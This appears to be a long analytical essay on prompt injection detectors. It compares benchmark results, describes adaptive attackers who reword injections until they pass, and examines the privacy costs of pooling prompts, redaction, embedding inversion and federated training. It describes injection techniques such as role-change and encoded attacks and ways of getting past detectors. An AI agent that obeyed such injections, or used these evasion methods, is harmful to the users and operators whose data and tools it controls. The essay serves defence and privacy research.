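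The way injections were selected may also make the test easier. To enter the dataset, a live web page first had to trigger an existing classifier or match one of 25 text patterns. Three language models then judged it twice each, and at least four of the six votes had to identify an injection. Attacks subtle enough to escape these checks would not be in the benchmark, so recall on BrowseSafe++ may overstate the share of attacks a detector would catch on the live web.

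The evidence does not show how well detectors work across languages. In 24.4 percent of pairs, the injection and the page have no language in common, most often because an English injection is on a page in another language. That mismatch might itself help a detector, so a detector that catches these attacks might not catch a Russian injection on a Russian page. Chen and colleagues count the languages but do not report detection scores for each one. Akhi does report results for prompts in other languages, but uses only eight attacks and eight harmless prompts, too few to support a conclusion.

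Attacks also change over time. Chen and colleagues classified each injection by technique, goal and place on the page, and had found 481 combinations by the end of 2025 and 614 by September 2026. Attempts to give the agent a new role grew from 21 percent of distinct injections in the last quarter of 2025 to 35 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Even a detector trained on an application's own traffic would therefore need regular testing on new data.

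### One detector on five test sets

Results for Protect AI's detector show how much performance can depend on the test set. In Akhi's comparison, it ranked first by a wide margin, with 93.6 percent accuracy. The table compares that result with four others for the same version. Every test except PromptShield used the detector's default threshold.

| Test data | Attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
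|---|---|---|
| Akhi's synthetic prompts | 92% | 3% |
| Human-written prompts published by deepset | 37% | 0% |
| Fomin's indirect injections and harmless inputs | 8% | 4% |
| PIDS-Bench attacks and harmless security-related prompts | 86% | 22% |
| PromptShield | 2% | 1%, fixed by the choice of threshold |

Much of the difference comes from the kinds of attack. Akhi's test set has 811 attacks, 480 of which are encoded or split into pieces. Protect AI's detector caught all but one of these 480. But it also flagged 44 of 50 harmless encoded requests in a separate test, so it probably succeeds partly by flagging any encoded text. The main test set has no harmless encoded text, so this doesn't lower the detector's accuracy there.

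The two sets of indirect injections are also very different. Akhi's set contains fairly open attacks on the model, such as an instruction inside a document to reveal the system prompt, and the detector caught 79 percent of them. Fomin's set comes from three datasets, including the email assistant contest and a collection of attacks hidden in tool results. Many of these attacks are instructions to do something that would be normal if the user had requested it, such as emailing someone a search history. A detector that looks for attacks on the model's instructions is unlikely to flag them.

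Input length may have contributed too. In the largest of Fomin's three datasets, the injection comes at the end of the email, table or code. Protect AI's detector accepts at most 512 tokens, so it may never have processed some of those injections.

The deepset data also shows that training on similar examples helps a detector. Protect AI's detector caught 22 of the 60 human-written injections in the test part, while deepset's own detector, which the company had trained on the rest of the dataset, caught 59.

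In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) found that the ranking of detector designs also changes with the test. Fine-tuned encoders did best on familiar data and on the main test with unfamiliar data. But a simple classifier that counts words and phrases remained competitive on a test that combined injections with harmless prompts full of trigger words. Akinrele and Gowda chose their thresholds without using any of the unfamiliar data, as an operator would have to.

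An operator therefore can't choose a detector from a published ranking alone. A better test would use the application's own harmless traffic, in the format the detector will receive, along with attacks suited to what the application can do. The harmless sample has to be large, because even 3,000 inputs without a false alarm would not rule out a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.

### Attackers who adapt

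All of these test sets are fixed. Attackers who adapt to a defence do far better than fixed test sets suggest, and in 2025 Nasr and colleagues defeated twelve recent defences this way. This is the most serious objection to relying on detectors, because even a detector that handled unfamiliar data perfectly could fail against someone who keeps rewriting an attack until it passes.

Proponents usually reply that detection is still useful as one layer of defence, because it makes attackers do more work and stops many who don't adapt. To test how much protection it adds, Chen and colleagues ran their adaptive attacks, with up to 64 attempts per task, against an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with and without BrowseSafe-Guard checking each page first.

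| | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded in their original wording | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Attacks that succeeded within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Attacks that succeeded within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| User tasks completed when there was no attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector blocked about two-thirds of the originally worded attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it only slowed down the adaptive attacker. It was more useful when the attacker wanted the agent to change something, such as a file or a setting, rather than just alter its answer. The success rate of those attacks within 64 attempts fell from 82 to 67 percent. However, the agent completed fewer of its users' tasks because the detector also blocked harmless pages.

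How much this delay helps depends on what the attacker can learn. The program that revised the attacks received a detailed explanation of each failure. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually gets much less feedback, and repeated attempts give the operator a chance to notice. But anyone can download an open detector and practise against it in private before sending anything.

A separate detection step can also catch attacks that the agent would follow, even when both use the same model. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to check pages for injections and, in a separate run, to carry out a user's task on the same pages. In 74 percent of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page in the detection run.

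The experiment also shows why a detector needs other defences behind it. With BrowseSafe-Guard in place, 862 of the 1,024 attacks eventually succeeded, 848 of them on a page that the detector had let through. Once an attack gets past the detector, the damage depends on what the agent is allowed to do. For example, if the agent has to ask the user before sending mail to a new address, the attacker still needs the user's approval.

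## Why operators pool prompts for detection

Detectors make many more mistakes on text unlike their training data, so developers want real prompts from the applications they hope to protect. They can get these prompts by pooling, which means collecting raw prompts from many users or organisations in one place. Jayathilaka (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning*, objects that current detectors "largely rely on centralized systems that require access to full prompt data".

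Operators use prompt data for three purposes, which have different requirements. A detector needs the full text of an input to score it, but only for a moment. Developers need a large collection of attacks and harmless text to train a detector or reset its threshold, but the collection doesn't have to include any particular person's prompt. Security teams need records they can search weeks or months later to trace an attack campaign.

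Operators can decide separately whether each use is central or local. Protect AI trained its detector centrally, but anyone can download it, score prompts on their own hardware and keep the records there. Microsoft scores prompts on its own servers but does not train on them. In the hybrid version of its product, the security company NeuralTrust sends detection policies from its own servers, while prompts and records stay on the customer's systems.

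### Hosted detection services

With a hosted detector, the application sends text to the provider's servers and gets back a verdict. Microsoft's Prompt Shields looks for attacks by the user and for instructions hidden in documents. It can check the user's input and the results of tool calls. For each request, it returns true or false for whether it detected an attack and whether it filtered the text. The operator can have it block attacks or just report them. According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure AI Content Safety*, which covers the service that includes Prompt Shields, the company does not store the text it receives, train on it or let employees review it.

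Google's Model Armor screens prompts before they reach the model and responses before they reach the user. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the service processes text in memory and discards it after analysis unless the operator turns on logging. It analyses each prompt without the earlier conversation and does not decode text in formats such as Base64, and an attacker could exploit either limit.

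Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, has a detector called Guardrails. The operator puts tags around the user's text, and Guardrails checks only what is inside them. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that a system prompt can look just like an attack. A bank might tell its model "You are a banking assistant", and an attacker might tell it "You are a chemistry expert". If the operator leaves out the tags when calling a model directly, Guardrails does not check for prompt attacks. Amazon still receives the whole prompt, because the tags only limit what Guardrails checks.

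A hosted service is convenient because the provider can respond to a new attack once for all its customers. AWS, for example, periodically updates the models behind Guardrails without customers having to do anything. But an update can change the false-positive rate on an operator's traffic, so the operator has to keep testing.

Testing can lead an operator to store prompts that the detector itself would have discarded. Google Cloud recommends starting Model Armor in a mode that logs what it detects but blocks nothing, so that the operator can adjust the settings before users notice any mistakes. The operator needs the logs to make these adjustments. If the operator logs the full checks, the entries include the prompt, the response and the verdict, according to Google Cloud's *Configure logging*. The operator controls these logs and decides how long to keep them.

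### When a hosted detector adds a reader

A hosted detector doesn't expose prompts to another company if the detector's provider already receives them. Suppose an email assistant uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon runs the model in its own accounts and does not give Anthropic access to the prompts. Adding Amazon's Guardrails as the detector therefore sends the emails to a company that already has them.

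The operator can also use Guardrails with a model that runs elsewhere, such as OpenAI's or Google's. Amazon then becomes a second company that receives the emails.

| Where the application's model runs | Where the detector runs | Who newly receives the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon Bedrock | Nobody |
| OpenAI's servers | Amazon Bedrock | Amazon |
| The operator's hardware | Google Cloud | Google |
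| OpenAI's servers | The operator's hardware | Nobody |

Using the same provider to run the model and detect injections can still increase exposure. The operator may turn on logging, or scan every email on arrival, including those the assistant would never have retrieved. Guardrails also has an optional setting that lets Amazon process requests in other regions. But the provider may already keep prompts for other reasons. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Bedrock stores most customers' traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days to look for abuse. This storage depends on the model, so removing Guardrails would not prevent it.

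If a detector runs on a separate security company's servers, that company can also read the prompts. Some of these companies, such as Lakera, offer their detector both as a cloud service and as software that customers can host themselves.

An operator can also use a small open model as a judge on its own hardware. *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) has one model argue that a prompt is an injection, another argue that it is harmless, and a third decide. With Gemma 3 12B in all three roles, CourtGuard caught 74 percent of a sample of attacks from the email assistant contest and flagged 26 percent of the harmless prompts from NotInject, a deliberately difficult set. A single Gemma judge caught 96 percent of the attacks but flagged 42 percent of the harmless prompts. Wu and Maslowski say that CourtGuard is not robust enough to fully protect an application.

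### The argument for pooling

None of these services needs to pool prompts in order to score them, since a server can discard each prompt once it has a verdict. The main case for pooling is about training, and it has four premises:

1. Attacks and harmless traffic differ from one application to another.
2. No single operator sees enough of them to train a good detector.
3. A wider pool of prompts produces a better detector.
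4. Only raw prompts will do.

If all four premises are true, operators who want good detectors have to share their users' prompts. But the premises are not equally true of attacks and harmless text, and the harmless text contains most of the private information.

### Differences between applications

Harmless traffic differs between applications. For example, Fomin's classifier flagged far more harmless Enron emails when its training data included no others.

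Attacks written for one application seem to work against others too. Abdelnabi and colleagues took attacks that people had written for an email assistant and put them, unchanged, in a file for a coding agent to analyse. Against GPT-4o, the attacks succeeded 37 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent in the original setting. When an LLM rewrote them to make an assistant delete calendar entries, 45 percent succeeded. These figures measure whether attacks work, not whether a detector catches them, but they suggest that a detector can learn from attacks on other applications.

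Pooling is also less useful when companies' harmless traffic differs greatly, because a detector for one company's email can learn less from another's. Jacob and colleagues found that adding chatbot conversations to their training data made their detector worse on application data.

### How much one operator sees

Few operators see many attacks. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found on the public web, an assistant that reads 10,000 pages a day would come across an injection about once every 12 days, so its operator would need decades to collect 1,000 examples.

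Harmless text is much easier to collect. The same assistant would read enough pages in a day or two to set a threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent. The pages would not need labels, because attacks would be too rare to affect the threshold much. A busy operator therefore has plenty of its own harmless text, which is the kind that matters most. The operator of a new application has none, and a company that sells detectors may have only its customers' traffic, so both have more reason to want a pool.

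### Whether more data makes a better detector

More training examples can improve a detector a lot, as they did for Jacob and colleagues, but a larger collection of attacks can also be mostly repeats.

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two programs that generate injections, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Developers use programs like these for red-teaming, or attacking their own system to find its weaknesses. Both programs use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many attacks and is rewarded for those that work. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69 percent of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 percent and produced 4,282.

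He and colleagues then trained agents to resist each program's attacks and tested them on 40 new tasks with three unfamiliar kinds of attack. They did this with two models and two training methods. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, in which the most successful of the three attacks hijacked the agent.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
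|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation of correct actions | 6 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation of correct actions | 6 | 5 |

PISmith supplied more attacks for both models, but its attacks produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons. Only the first difference is large, and the others are only one or two tasks. The test was also unusually hard, because the researchers chose tasks on which simple attacks had already beaten an unprotected Qwen3-4B (Zorz, 2026, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*). The experiment is good evidence that more attacks don't guarantee a stronger agent, but weak evidence that they usually make it weaker.

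He and colleagues think the programs kept reusing a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. Both programs have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so they treat a reworded trick as new. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that most earlier programs for generating injections were designed for a high success rate, without variety as an explicit goal.

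To test this explanation, He and colleagues had an LLM describe how each successful attack worked, and reduced the descriptions to a smaller set of strategies. They scored how well those strategies explained attacks from another source, on a scale from 0 to 1. A program's score should have kept rising if it kept finding new strategies. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the early stages. The researchers' own program, which gets an extra reward for using a new strategy, reached about 0.6. The scores depend on an LLM's judgement, but they fit the explanation.

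These experiments trained agents, so they don't directly show what happens to detectors. Akhi's results suggest that variety matters for detectors too, since a handful of examples of unfamiliar attack types greatly improved accuracy on them. Pooling prompts from many operators would help if different attackers were targeting them in different ways, but less if one campaign had hit them all, because the pool would then contain thousands of copies of the same attack.

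Private training data does not guarantee a better detector either. Microsoft trained the Prompt Shields classifier in the email assistant contest on a proprietary dataset, while TaskTracker's training data came from public text. On second-phase attacks that triggered the sending tool, two versions of the classifier had recall of 43 and 49 percent, while three versions of TaskTracker had between 90 and nearly 100 percent. TaskTracker also has the advantage of using the user's request, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training data. At the contest's thresholds, the classifier flagged none of 1,000 real Enron emails, while two versions of TaskTracker flagged 4.0 and 5.7 percent.

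### Attack samples and harmless prompts

Developers can get examples of attacks without collecting anyone's private prompts. The email assistant contest produced 208,095 distinct attacks, and the participants agreed in advance that the organisers could publish them. The dataset contains no personal information, and its licence lets anyone use it. Three earlier contests, in which people attacked a model directly, released between 137,000 and more than 600,000 attacks each. Jayathilaka was therefore wrong to write in 2025 that no public datasets of prompt injection attacks existed.

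Contests can also produce variety. In the second phase, the organisers of the email assistant contest blocked close copies of earlier attacks, so participants had to find new ones. When Abdelnabi and colleagues sorted the attacks into 500 groups by wording, the 20 largest groups had only 1,000 to 3,000 attacks each. But almost all the attacks aimed to make the assistant send an email, so a developer who wants to protect a payment system would need other attacks.

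LLMs can help fill such gaps. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 extract 12 families of techniques from successful attacks and write 500 new attacks based on them. Without revision, 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. Descriptions of the techniques were enough to produce new attacks, so companies could share those instead of prompts.

Realistic harmless prompts are much harder to replace. Real emails are longer and messier than harmless ones written for a dataset, with forwarded threads, signatures and replies between the lines. The LLM judge in the contest flagged none of the synthetic emails but 5 percent of the Enron ones. The combined defence, which flags an email if any of the contest's detectors does, had a false alarm rate of 10 percent on the Enron emails. The harmless prompts that Shire and Kim wrote for training were a similarly poor substitute for other people's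 prompts.

The data developers most need to reduce false alarms is also the most sensitive. The Enron emails are public only because US regulators released them while investigating the company. Few companies would volunteer their employees' correspondence, and few users would want a chatbot's operator to publish their conversations.

This is the best argument for using raw prompts, but it does not show that the prompts have to leave the operator. An operator can set a detection threshold using its own traffic, or fine-tune a public detector on it, without sending the text to anyone. Several operators can also train a detector together by federated learning, in which each keeps its prompts and shares only model updates.

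### Records of attacks across services

Tracing a campaign is harder locally because it involves comparing activity across services. *BinaryShield* (Gill, Isak and Dressman, 2025) describes a company that runs one AI assistant for businesses and another for consumers. If the business service detects a new attack, the same attack may have gone unnoticed in the consumer service for months. With a copy of the prompt, the consumer service's security team could search its logs for similar attacks, find out who sent them, and improve its detector.

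Gill and colleagues at Microsoft say that privacy rules often prevent services from sharing prompts, even when the services belong to the same company. Antivirus companies solved a similar problem by exchanging short signatures of malicious files. The researchers similarly propose sharing a fingerprint of each prompt, which lets another service look for similar text without receiving the original.

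Sharing only flagged prompts would put less private text in the pool, but the pool would still include ordinary users' prompts. Where attacks are rare, most flagged prompts are usually false alarms, so most of the pool would come from innocent people unless someone read the prompts first and removed the false alarms. Gill and colleagues remove names, account numbers and other personal details before fingerprinting a prompt, partly to protect these users, but they warn that the remaining text can still reveal private information.

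## What pooled prompts expose

A prompt can reveal someone's job, debts or illness without containing a name. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) examines complete ChatGPT histories donated by paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. An LLM labelled 1,242,109 messages and found personal information in 34.5 percent of them.

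The categories were broad, so the total includes many messages that few people would mind sharing. A quarter of the flagged messages were about work or education, and 19 percent were about lifestyle and habits. Messages about health, religion, ethnicity, politics and sex made up about 14 percent of those flagged, or roughly one message in 20 overall. Another 8,000 or so contained account credentials. The rates may differ in other countries and among people who would refuse to donate their chats.

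On average, the first half of a user's history contained 52 percent of that user's personal disclosures, so an operator who pooled only recent prompts would still collect them at much the same rate. Pooling prompts without account details would still expose personal information. *Trust No Bot* (2024) found deeply personal disclosures in *WildChat*, a public collection of chatbot conversations whose users did not have to create an account or enter any personal information.

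An application's prompts also contain text by people who have never used it. To catch indirect injection, an email assistant has to screen the messages it retrieves, including those from a user's relatives, patients or clients. These people did not choose the assistant and may not know it exists, so they are unlikely to ask its operator to delete anything. Logs from AI agents can expose companies too. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that such logs contain private prompts, tool results and proprietary workflows.

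### Leaks and access by staff

A security researcher gained access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of the app Chat & Ask AI, according to Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026). In some of them, users asked for help writing suicide notes. The app passes messages to models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it had also kept its own copy, which could leak without any mistake by those companies. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* attributes the leak to a misconfiguration of Google Firebase, a platform for building mobile apps.

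Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes how an AI agent from CodeWall broke into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey, through a SQL injection flaw on 28 February 2026. In under two hours, the agent had access to 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 confidential files and 3.68 million document passages that Lilli could retrieve. Some chats were about client work, so the breach exposed the clients' business as well as McKinsey's. The agent could also rewrite 95 system prompts, which would have let an attacker change how Lilli behaved.

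Screening software can expose secrets to staff. LiteLLM is a gateway that sends an application's requests to different model providers. LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a flaw that affected customers who had added their own detector. If the detector returned the full request, LiteLLM's logs could include the API keys sent with it, in plain text. Administrators with access to the spending logs could then read the keys, as could anyone with access to the monitoring system that received them.

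Business Insider reported in August 2025 that contractors who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbot had seen users' names, phone numbers and photographs. A company that pools prompts to train a detector may also need reviewers to separate real attacks from false alarms.

### The ChatGPT logs in court

A court can order a company to keep prompts or hand them over. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. The Times and other publishers sought ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often the chatbot reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. These included conversations users had chosen to delete, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. The company says it has since restored users' control over their chats.

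The next dispute was over how many conversations OpenAI had to produce. OpenAI says the Times initially demanded 1.4 billion. In their motion for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026), the publishers say they asked for a sample of 120 million and accepted 20 million as a first step. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had warned that the logs often exceeded 5,000 words and might include addresses or passwords. OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample, but Wang ordered it to do so, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

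Wang considered three safeguards sufficient, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The sample was a small fraction of the tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted how the parties could use the material. Stein considered the users' privacy interest weaker than that of people whose calls had been wiretapped, because the users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. That reasoning is less convincing for people whose emails an assistant retrieves from a user's inbox, because they gave those emails only to the recipient.

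In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Whitford and Rubenfeld's *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (2026) reported that the parties would discuss privacy safeguards for these logs in a confidential conference.

The number matches two collections that News Plaintiffs describe, one of 78 million conversations and one of 10 million. They say OpenAI had assembled the larger one by June 2023 for Project Giraffe, an internal project that included a filter to stop its models from reproducing copyrighted text. This account comes from OpenAI's opponents in the lawsuit, and the public version of the motion blacks out much of the testimony about how OpenAI used the conversations. OpenAI's terms may well have allowed this reuse.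 But people wrote these messages to get help from a chatbot, OpenAI reused them to test its models, and that second collection then became evidence in a lawsuit.

The publishers also allege that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the preservation order, including about 5 percent of the conversations chosen for the sample. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. Wang asked both sides for a briefing schedule on the request in July, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported that the wider case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling on 2 November.

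A company that pools prompts cannot guarantee that it will delete them on schedule, because once it expects a lawsuit, deleting them as it promised its users may count as destroying evidence. It can limit this risk by collecting less data.

### How long providers keep prompts

A retention period of "30 days" may cover only one stage of storage. News Plaintiffs say that OpenAI keeps its logs in searchable tables for 30 days, then either deletes them or compresses them for longer storage.

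Providers can keep conversations they single out for much longer. The table compares Anthropic's and Google's 2025 consumer terms with those of LangSmith, which developers use to record what their applications do. The LangSmith figures come from a blog post, tianpan.co's *The AI Observability Leak* (2026).

| Service | Ordinary conversations | Conversations kept longer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, consumer version | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them | Up to two years if flagged for breaking the usage policy |
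| Gemini app | 18 months by default | Up to three years if a human reviewer has read them |
| LangSmith | 14 days | 400 days if someone has attached feedback |

Anthropic's 2025 terms also allowed it to keep its safety classifier scores for up to seven years. Users who let Anthropic train on their new chats agreed to a five-year retention period for them, even if the chats were not flagged.

These rules don't specifically address prompt injection, but an operator who kept flagged prompts longer for training or investigations would create the same two-tier system. Where attacks are rare and most flags are false alarms, most of the prompts kept longer would come from people who had done nothing wrong.

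Some detectors often flag harmless prompts about security, so an operator that used one and kept the flagged prompts would store far more from people who write about security than from people who ask for recipes. Deleting each flagged prompt once a reviewer clears it would help, but the reviewer would still have read it.

### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers any information about an identifiable person. Under its principle of purpose limitation, an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and must not then use it in ways incompatible with them. If a user asks an assistant to summarise an email, the company can easily justify scoring the email for prompt injection as part of running the assistant safely. It is harder to justify adding the email to a collection for training a detector that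 the company will sell.

The GDPR allows some new uses of data collected for another purpose. To decide whether a new use is allowed, the organisation must consider how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and whether there are safeguards such as encryption. Companies can reach different answers on the same facts.

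Under a second principle, data minimisation, an organisation may use only the personal data it needs for its purpose. A related rule limits how long it can keep data in a form that identifies people. Under the minimisation principle, an operator would struggle to justify sending raw prompts to a shared pool to set a detector's threshold if it could do so on its own servers. Pooling is easier to justify for an investigation that has to compare attacks on several services and has no less intrusive way to match them.

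The organisation also needs a legal basis. One option is legitimate interest, which requires the organisation to show that its interest is real, that the processing is necessary for it, and that the interests and rights of the people affected do not outweigh it. The GDPR's introductory text recognises network and information security as such an interest, as long as the processing is strictly necessary and proportionate. Stopping an injection that would steal a user's email fits that description well, much better than stopping a user from making a shop's chatbot write poems, though a detector might flag both.

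Under the GDPR, an organisation that relies on a legitimate interest also needs a specific exception, such as explicit consent, to process health data or other special categories, which include religion, ethnicity, political opinions and sexual orientation. A general interest in security is not one of the exceptions. By the count above, roughly one chat message in 20 could fall into these categories. A company that pools whole prompts would struggle to keep such messages out, and a user cannot consent on behalf of a friend whose email mentions an illness.

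An organisation that obtains someone's data from another party must normally tell that person, but is exempt where this would take disproportionate effort. The person can also object to processing based on a legitimate interest. These rights are of limited use to someone who emails a stranger's AI assistant without knowing that a detector will keep a copy of the email.

The GDPR sets no maximum false-positive rate or fixed retention period for flagged prompts, leaving both to judgement. It exempts anonymous information, so a company might hope to avoid these problems by redacting prompts or converting them into embeddings before pooling them.

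### Redaction

Redaction software removes names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details, or replaces them with placeholders. This makes a leak less damaging, but the remaining facts can still reveal something private when combined. *QuasiLeak-Bench* (2026) gives the example of a guest who asks a landlord for a fridge that stays cold, a juice box by the bed and a list of carbohydrates in grams. Together these requests suggest diabetes, though none of them proves much alone.

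The benchmark contains 5,000 synthetic messages with such combinations planted in them. A detector has to find the complete set of clues and name the fact they reveal. The score works like F1, with partial credit for incomplete sets and no credit for facts the sender was happy to share. Three standard tools for tagging personal information scored 0 out of 100. This is unsurprising, since their developers built them to find explicit details, but many redaction systems rely on them. People working unaided scored 23.0 on a sample of 200 messages, so a human check would miss most combinations too.

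The best general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 75.4, but using it means sending the unredacted message to OpenAI. The best model with at most 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, scored 24.2. A 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 3,500 of the messages scored 79.8 on new ones. Local redaction could therefore become much better, though the test messages came from the same process as the training messages, so the fine-tuned model may do worse on real email.

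Zaman and Garimella tested what a model could infer from real chat histories after they removed messages in which users directly stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They asked Llama-3.3-70B to guess details about 1,057 users. It guessed the right gender for about 76 percent of them, while always guessing "man" would have been right for 66 percent. It identified only half of the women correctly, often because it took technical questions as a sign that the user was a man.

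The model did better on country, with an F1 of 0.86 averaged across the four countries. But the filter did not target statements about location, and the use of Portuguese made many Brazilians easy to recognise, so the experiment is weak evidence about carefully redacted text. Gender and country do not identify anyone on their own, but the danger is greater when someone can combine them with a job, an illness and a small town, or match the text to another set of records. The GDPR test is whether anyone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, so the result can change as models improve or other data becomes available.

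Heavier redaction makes a pool less useful. OpenAI first produced its sample of 20 million conversations with more than 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, or nearly 1,000 per conversation. Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January 2026. The News Plaintiffs complained that even this version hid some of their own web domains, making it harder to search. A security team would have the same trouble tracing an attack by the web address that received the stolen data.

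### Reconstructing text from embeddings

Another proposal is to share only the prompts' embeddings, but an attacker can turn sentence embeddings back into nearly the original text. Yu and colleagues rejected this option for their own shared detector for that reason, even though many detectors need only embeddings as input and a person can't read the several hundred numbers in each one.

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues, describes Vec2Text, a method that recovers text from its embedding by repeated guessing. Let φ be the embedding model, *x* the secret text and *e* = φ(*x*) the embedding the attacker has obtained. The attacker first embeds a large amount of public text and uses the pairs of texts and embeddings to train a model that generates text from an embedding. Given *e*, this model produces a first guess, *x*₀, which is often on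 the right subject but has much of the wording wrong.

The attacker then embeds the guess and compares φ(*x*₀) with *e*. A second model, the corrector, receives both embeddings, the difference between them and the guess itself, and writes a better guess. Each round repeats the step:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = corrector(*e*, *x*ₖ, φ(*x*ₖ))

If the secret text was "Please send the signed contract to Dana today" and the first guess was "Please email Dana the contract", the corrector can use the difference between their embeddings to infer what is missing. The attacker can also keep several candidates each round and continue with those whose embeddings are closest to *e*.

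Morris and colleagues recovered 92 percent of 32-token texts exactly, using up to 50 rounds and several candidates. They also recovered 89 percent of patients' full names from short extracts of clinical notes. Longer text was much harder to recover word for word. For passages of up to 128 tokens embedded with an OpenAI model, they recovered only about 8 percent exactly, though many of the other reconstructions were close to the original.

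A single embedding of a long email may therefore hide its exact wording. But a detector that splits the email into short segments to find an injection would produce several embeddings, and the text of each segment would be easier to reconstruct. The same attack would work on any embedding recovered from the model updates in federated training.

Vec2Text requires the attacker to run the embedding model on other text, both for training and for checking guesses. In a shared detection scheme, every participant would need that model anyway. Even keeping the model secret may not be enough. In 2025, Jha and colleagues showed in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* that an attacker could translate embeddings from an unknown model into those of a familiar one, without having any text embedded by both models. They then reconstructed text from the translated embeddings of corporate emails.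 For some pairs of models, an LLM judged that the reconstructions revealed information about up to 80 percent of the emails. The reconstructions were less exact than Vec2Text's, but an attacker may need only the subject of an email or the name of a client.

Morris and colleagues found that adding a little random noise to embeddings made Vec2Text much less accurate at reconstructing the text, while barely affecting search quality. But an attacker who trained the corrector on noisy embeddings might do better, and a detector may need finer distinctions than a search engine does. An operator relying on noise would have to test both possibilities before treating the embeddings as safe to share.

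## Training a detector by federated learning

Operators can use federated learning to train a detector together while each keeps its own prompts. The participants, called clients, can be phones, services or companies. They send model updates to a server, which combines them. The updates can still leak information about the prompts, and a malicious client can sabotage the model. Operators will also want to know how much less accurate the detector will be than one trained on pooled prompts.

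### Federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard method, federated averaging. One round has four steps:

1. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current model, *w*.
2. Each chosen client *k* starts from *w* and takes one or more training steps on its own data.
3. The client sends its new model, *w*ₖ, to the server.
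4. The server averages the new models, giving more weight to clients with more data.

The average is

*w*′ = Σₖ (*n*ₖ / *n*) *w*ₖ,

where *n*ₖ is the number of examples client *k* has and *n* is the total. Suppose three companies have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 prompts, and after local training one weight in their models is 0.5, 0.2 and −0.4. The new shared weight is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.32. A plain average would be 0.1, because the smallest company would count as much as the largest.

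If every client takes part and takes one step per round using all of its data, federated averaging is equivalent to training on the pooled data. Each client moves the model in the direction that reduces its own errors, and the weighted average of those moves is the same as one step on the pooled data. Training this way takes many rounds, so McMahan and colleagues let clients take many steps between averages. In one experiment, 100 clients trained a network to recognise handwritten digits. The network needed 626 rounds to reach 99 percent accuracy with one step per round, and 20 rounds with about 300 steps per round.

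That result was for digits distributed to clients at random. When most clients had examples of only two digits, the same change reduced the number of rounds from 483 to 229, and some other settings with several local steps needed more rounds than a single step did.

### Why unlike clients pull the model apart

A client that takes many training steps on its own data moves towards the model that suits that data best. Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, call this client drift. The server then averages the clients' models, but the average of the clients' best models is generally not the best model for all of their data.

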